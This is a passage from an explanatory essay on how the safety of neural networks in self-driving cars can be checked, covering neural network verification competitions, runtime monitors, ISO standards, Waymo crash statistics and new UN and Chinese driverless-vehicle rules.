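Systems that learn from data can so far meet those requirements only in part. Engineers can prove useful facts about small neural networks that control machines, and they can put a verified safety check around larger ones. But nobody has proved that a network will recognise every pedestrian, mainly because it is hard to write down what such a proof would have to show.

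### Nobody can specify a pedestrian

A specification for a brake program can say "if there is any pressure, reduce it", because pressure is a number. The matching specification for a camera system would be "if there is a pedestrian in the image, report one". But the camera supplies a grid of brightness values, and no formula picks out the grids that contain a pedestrian. If one did, the network would hardly be needed. The formula would have to include a child half hidden by a parked car and a man carrying a mattress, but exclude a lamp post.

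Developers therefore collect labelled pictures and train the network on them. The labels serve as a specification, but they give the right answer only for those pictures, and the network's behaviour on anything else is hard to bound. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe a network that recognises road signs. It got 96 per cent of German test signs right, but only 88 per cent of Belgian signs and 82 per cent of Chinese ones, even though the testers had removed the types of sign that Germany doesn't use.

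One workaround is to specify the images indirectly. For another problem in the competition, researchers trained a network to draw camera images of a vehicle from five numbers, one for its distance and four that vary the surroundings. "Every image of a car about 10 metres ahead" then becomes a range for each number, and a verifier can check that a second network estimates the distance correctly throughout those ranges. However, the proof covers only images that the first network can draw.

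### How much driving would be enough?

If there is no specification to prove the system against, the obvious alternative is to drive the car and count failures. If dangerous failures happen at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). To be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below λ, a team needs that chance to be 5 per cent or less, so λT must be at least 3. For a rate of one in 100 million hours, that gives the 300 million hours (34 years for 1,000 vehicles) mentioned earlier. If one failure occurs during the test, the team needs about 474 million hours, or 54 years.

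The calculation also makes three assumptions that suit a learned component badly:

- The failure rate is constant. A network's mistakes may instead cluster, for example on the first day of snow.
- The test conditions are representative. A million hours on dry motorways are weak evidence about unlit streets.
- The software stays the same. Retraining a network can change its behaviour anywhere, including on roads where it used to do well.

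The last assumption is especially a problem for a company that updates its cars every month. A thousand cars running nonstop log about 730,000 hours in a month. Even with no failures, those hours support only the claim that the failure rate is below about 4 per million hours, which is 400 times the required limit.

Simulation is much faster. *TeraSim* (2025) ran about 6,000 simulated drives on the route-planning part of Autoware Universe, an open-source driving program. It measured about 4.2 crashes per thousand miles, roughly 2,000 times its figure for human drivers. But it gave the planner the exact position of everything around it, so it did not test the part that has to recognise pedestrians. A few dozen simulated crashes are enough to show that a program is bad, but showing that it is good is much harder, because that depends on whether the simulator produces rare events as often as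 real roads do.

### Proving things about a network

A trained network is a mathematical function, so it is possible to prove things about it. Competitors in VNN-COMP receive a network, a precondition on its inputs and a postcondition on its outputs, which is the same basic form as Hoare and He's designs. The competitors' programs must either prove that the postcondition holds for every input that meets the precondition or find one for which it fails.

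Most networks in the competition use a simple operation called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers alone. Suppose a tiny network computes ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), where x lies between −1 and 1, and we want to prove that the output never exceeds 1.5. Each term lies between 0 and 1, so the simplest calculation gives a maximum of 2, which is too high to prove the claim. The true maximum is lower because the two terms can't both be positive. The verifier therefore splits the problem into two cases. If x is negative, the first term is zero; otherwise, the second term is zero. In both cases the output is at most 1, which proves the claim.

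The best verifiers work this way, with much tighter bounds and fast graphics processors. The difficulty is the number of splits. If 50 ReLUs could each be active or inactive, there are up to 2⁵⁰ cases, about a million billion, and the verifier has to rule out most of them in bulk.

The winner in 2026, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. It proved 1,982 properties and found counterexamples to 1,182. The networks in the competition vary enormously in size:

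| Network's task | Parameters | What the verifier has to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Flying a small drone | 275 | The drone stays stable within a region |
| Nine standard control problems | 1,000–4,000 | The system stays safe from every state in a set |
| Advising aircraft how to avoid a collision | 13,000 | Ten rules about the advice |
| Labelling photographs (small transformers) | 68,000–76,000 | The label survives tiny changes in brightness |
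| Recognising road signs | 0.9–1.8 million | The label survives small changes in brightness |
| Labelling photographs (VGG-16) | 138 million | The label survives changes to one or more pixels |

What a proof covers matters more than the size of the network, so the last row is less of a breakthrough than it looks. Most of the image problems cover only one picture and near-identical copies of it, which is not enough to show that a car is safe. In one set, for example, the verifier has to show that the label stays the same when the camera moves by a hundredth of a millimetre.

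Even these modest guarantees reduce a network's accuracy. Kaulen trained networks so that verifiers could prove properties of them, using small photographs in ten categories. One network labelled 84 per cent of the unaltered photographs correctly, but the verifier could prove for only 66 per cent that the label was correct and would not change if each pixel changed by up to 2 brightness steps out of 255. For a network trained to withstand 8 steps, the figures were 57 and 35 per cent.

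The results for controllers are more useful to a brake designer, because a controller's inputs are quantities such as speed and angle, for which engineers can write specifications. In the nine control problems, the verifier has to prove that every state in a set is safe and that the controller never takes the system out of that set. Together these guarantee safety indefinitely, but only for the model of the system. In the drone problem, even the equations of motion are a neural network trained to imitate a drone, so whether the proof holds for a real drone depends on how good the imitation is.

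Researchers at ECNU have also moved verification into training. In 2022 Peng Jin, Min Zhang and colleagues (not including He Jifeng) presented Trainify, a method that divides a system's possible states into a limited number of blocks and trains the controller to respond to blocks, which makes the result small enough for a model checker. If the checker finds a violation, the method divides the blocks more finely and trains again. The team demonstrated it on six classic control problems, which are far simpler than driving. Trainify is about as close as current research comes to He Jifeng's demand for safety mechanisms early in development.

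Verifiers can have bugs too. Eight of the 13 programs in VNN-COMP gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Vibecheck, which came second, wasn't among them, although its two developers had an AI coding tool write it over two months. The organisers can test a counterexample by running the network on it, but they can't check a claimed proof so easily. Their long-term goal is to require verifiers to produce checkable proofs.

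### A verified check around the network

Engineers can avoid verifying a large network by passing each of its commands through a runtime monitor, like the one described earlier for the pressure vessel, and providing a simple, verified fallback.

Such a monitor needs a set S of recoverable states, from which the fallback can always keep the system safe. It accepts a command only if the system will still be in S after the command takes effect, whatever disturbance occurs. Regardless of how the network works, a system that starts in S stays in S, because each accepted command keeps it there and the fallback takes over before a rejected command can take effect.

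This suits railways well. Suppose a network drives a metro train to save energy. The train is moving at 20 metres a second, and its emergency brakes take 2 seconds to grip, then guarantee a deceleration of 0.8 metres per second squared. The train travels 40 metres before the brakes grip and needs another 250 metres to stop. As long as the monitor triggers the brakes before the train is within 290 metres of the limit set by the trackside computer, the train will stop in time however the network drives. The limit comes from conventional software that engineers can verify separately.

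A car on a road has no trackside computer to supply the positions of pedestrians, so its monitor has to rely on perception, which is usually the learned part of the system. Ranjbar and colleagues bound the network's error and calculate every state that the car could reach given that bound. Suppose a car travels at 15 metres a second, brakes at 5 metres per second squared and reacts in 0.2 seconds. It needs 25.5 metres to stop. If the network may overestimate distances by up to 2 metres, the car must brake when the estimate falls to 27.5 metres, which keeps it safe despite the network's error.

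But this works only if the bound is right, and an error bound in metres does not cover a pedestrian whom the network misses altogether. Ranjbar and colleagues recommend detecting unfamiliar inputs early and switching to a safe fallback. They describe a detector for LiDAR data that was right about 90 per cent of the time in a test with artificial anomalies. Such a detector may give a helpful warning, but it is far less reliable than a brake.

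A better option may be for the monitor to use LiDAR or radar to detect whether something solid is in the way, which is easier because it doesn't have to recognize pedestrians. The vehicle will sometimes brake unnecessarily for harmless objects, and the sensors can still miss things.

The design of the driving software also affects what a monitor can inspect. *Recent Advances in Autonomous Driving Safety* (Wang, Li and Zhao, 2026) describes a shift from separate modules to "end-to-end" networks, which turn sensor data into a driving plan, and to models that also reason in language. Software built from modules produces a list of detected objects that a monitor can inspect, but an end-to-end network may not, so its designers have to add such an output or give the monitor its own sensors.

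### Harm without a fault

Suppose a neural network mistakes a white lorry for bright sky, even though the camera and processor work perfectly and the program runs exactly as written. ISO 26262 is little help here because nothing has broken. ISO 21448 (2022), on the "safety of the intended functionality", covers such cases. Wang, Shao and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Survey on an Emerging Safety Challenge for Autonomous Vehicles* that the standard deals with harm from shortcomings in the intended function or in its implementation.

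Engineers who follow ISO 21448 look for triggering conditions, such as low sun or an unusual vehicle, that turn a shortcoming in the system into a hazard. They classify situations as known or unknown, and as hazardous or not. They then make the known hazards acceptably rare by improving the system or restricting where it can operate, and search for unknown ones through testing and analysis. The standard sets no universal failure rate, so the developer has to choose and justify a criterion for acceptable risk. The developer also cannot be sure how many unknown hazards remain.

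ISO/PAS 8800, a voluntary specification published in December 2024, adds guidance for AI in road vehicles. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) used a draft of it in *A Safety Assessment Method for AI-Powered Automated Driving Systems* to propose a process for the whole life of a system. Developers first give the AI component its own safety requirements. They then check the quality and labelling of the training data, test the component alone and in the vehicle, and watch for new risks after sale. If a serious risk has no quick remedy, they restrict the system's use and tell its users.

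Much of this matches what He Jifeng asks for, particularly safety work throughout development. But Chen, Li and colleagues admit that it is hard to trace requirements in detail to their implementation in a learned component. They suggest analysing how far the model can be trusted and which inputs cause which outputs. They also say it is currently difficult to set specific limits on the remaining risk for every kind of AI a car might use.

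### Sifakis and the crash statistics

Joseph Sifakis shared the 2007 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for his work on model checking, so he comes from much the same tradition as He Jifeng. In *Can We Trust Autonomous Systems?*, a 2019 lecture at the Heidelberg Laureate Forum, he said that engineers cannot give assurance that learned components are trustworthy. He criticised car makers for treating millions of miles driven as proof of safety, and public authorities for letting them certify their own cars. In aviation, he said, regulators certify an aircraft as a finished product and the maker can't then change a line of software, whereas car companies update critical software every month.

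Sifakis has not softened his position much since. In *AI: Understanding the challenges, seizing the opportunities* (2026), he writes that there are "no techniques for assessing the reliability of AI systems" and that traditional model-based validation no longer applies. Sifakis would still allow AI in machines, but he wants designs that combine learned and conventional parts, much more rigorous testing and simulation, and monitors to make up for the missing guarantees.

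Taken literally, his claim about validation is too strong, because the competition results include model-based proofs about learned controllers. But he is right about the systems he cares most about, which have to interpret a busy street.

The opposing view is that people should judge automated cars by how often they crash. Nobody demands a mathematical proof from human drivers, and a crash rate includes the effects of every mistake, even ones no engineer thought of. The best evidence comes from Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises the peer-reviewed comparisons by Kusano and colleagues, who work for Waymo. Over 7.1 million miles, Waymo's cars had 80 per cent fewer crashes with a reported injury and 55 per cent fewer crashes reported to the police than the human benchmark. A 2025 study extended the comparison to 56.7 million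 miles and 11 types of crash. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at junctions.

Insurance data support the same conclusion. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports on a study of 25.3 million miles, in which Waymo had 88 per cent fewer property damage claims and 92 per cent fewer injury claims than human drivers. Waymo also had 86 and 90 per cent fewer, respectively, than drivers of recent cars with modern safety aids.

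These are large effects, and it would be unreasonable to dismiss them because no theorem supports them. They also make Sifakis's 2019 complaint about mileage look dated, because the studies compare crash rates with a human benchmark instead of just counting miles. But they have limits:

- Deaths are too rare to judge. American roads have about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so human drivers would have caused fewer than one over 56.7 million miles. Showing a lower rate with 95 per cent confidence would take about 250 million miles without a death.
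- The results apply to the cities, weather and speeds in which Waymo operates. They can't simply be transferred to another company's car or to a snowy mountain road.
- A fleet shares its mistakes. One driver's lapse affects one car, but a bad update could affect thousands of cars on the same night.
- Crash rates arrive late. Someone has to approve the cars before they have driven the miles.

Even a very good crash record falls short of the targets for safety-critical hardware. Waymo passed 200 million driverless miles in February 2026, or 10 million hours at an average of 20 miles an hour. If no dangerous failure had occurred in that time, the record would support a failure rate of 3 in 10 million hours, which is 30 times the strictest automotive target. That target covers random hardware failures in a single function, though, while crash rates cover everything that can go wrong on a road,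 including other people's driving. A car that meets the hardware target could therefore still have a poor crash record, or the reverse.

### What the rules now require

Regulators have mostly combined evidence about the car with evidence about the company that makes it. In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully driverless vehicles. According to Xinhua's *UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role* (2026), manufacturers must have audited safety management for the whole life of the driving system, test it credibly, and present structured evidence that it poses no unreasonable risk. They must also monitor and report on its performance in use and fit a system that stores driving data. The rules take effect in January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026).

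China helped draft the UN rules and then wrote its own, more detailed standard, GB 44721-2026, which becomes mandatory on 1 July 2027. It covers Level 3 systems, which can hand control back to a driver, and Level 4 systems, which don't rely on a driver within the conditions they are designed for. China's industry ministry says a system must be at least as safe as a competent and attentive human driver and must not create unreasonable risk. Manufacturers have to test their systems in simulation, on closed tracks and on public roads.

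A competent, attentive driver is an easy standard to understand, but it is hard to measure a system against it because crash statistics also include drivers who were drunk, tired or looking at their phones. A system could crash less often than the average driver and still fall short of that standard.

The standard also requires a fallback. Sun Hang, one of its drafters, told Xinhua that a Level 3 car should aim to stop safely at the roadside without obstructing traffic, and a Level 4 car should aim to reach a safe area away from traffic. This is much harder than stopping a metro train, because the car has to find its way there, possibly using the perception system that has just had problems. A Level 3 car must also judge whether the driver can take over, using at least two signs such as closed eyes or a lowered head. It must do this at least every 30 seconds, in which time a car at 108 kilometres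 an hour travels 900 metres.

Both sets of rules come close to He Jifeng's demand for safety from the start, since they require manufacturers to manage risk from design onwards. They match his demand for verifiability less closely. The ministry's summary lists tests and company procedures as evidence, but not formal proof, and requiring proof would currently amount to banning networks that recognise pedestrians. The published summaries don't list a requirement to explain individual decisions either. The rules come closer to his demand for traceability, at least in his sense of finding out who was responsible. Investigators should be able to use the stored data to establish whether the person or the machine was driving, even if they can't explain why the network made its mistake.
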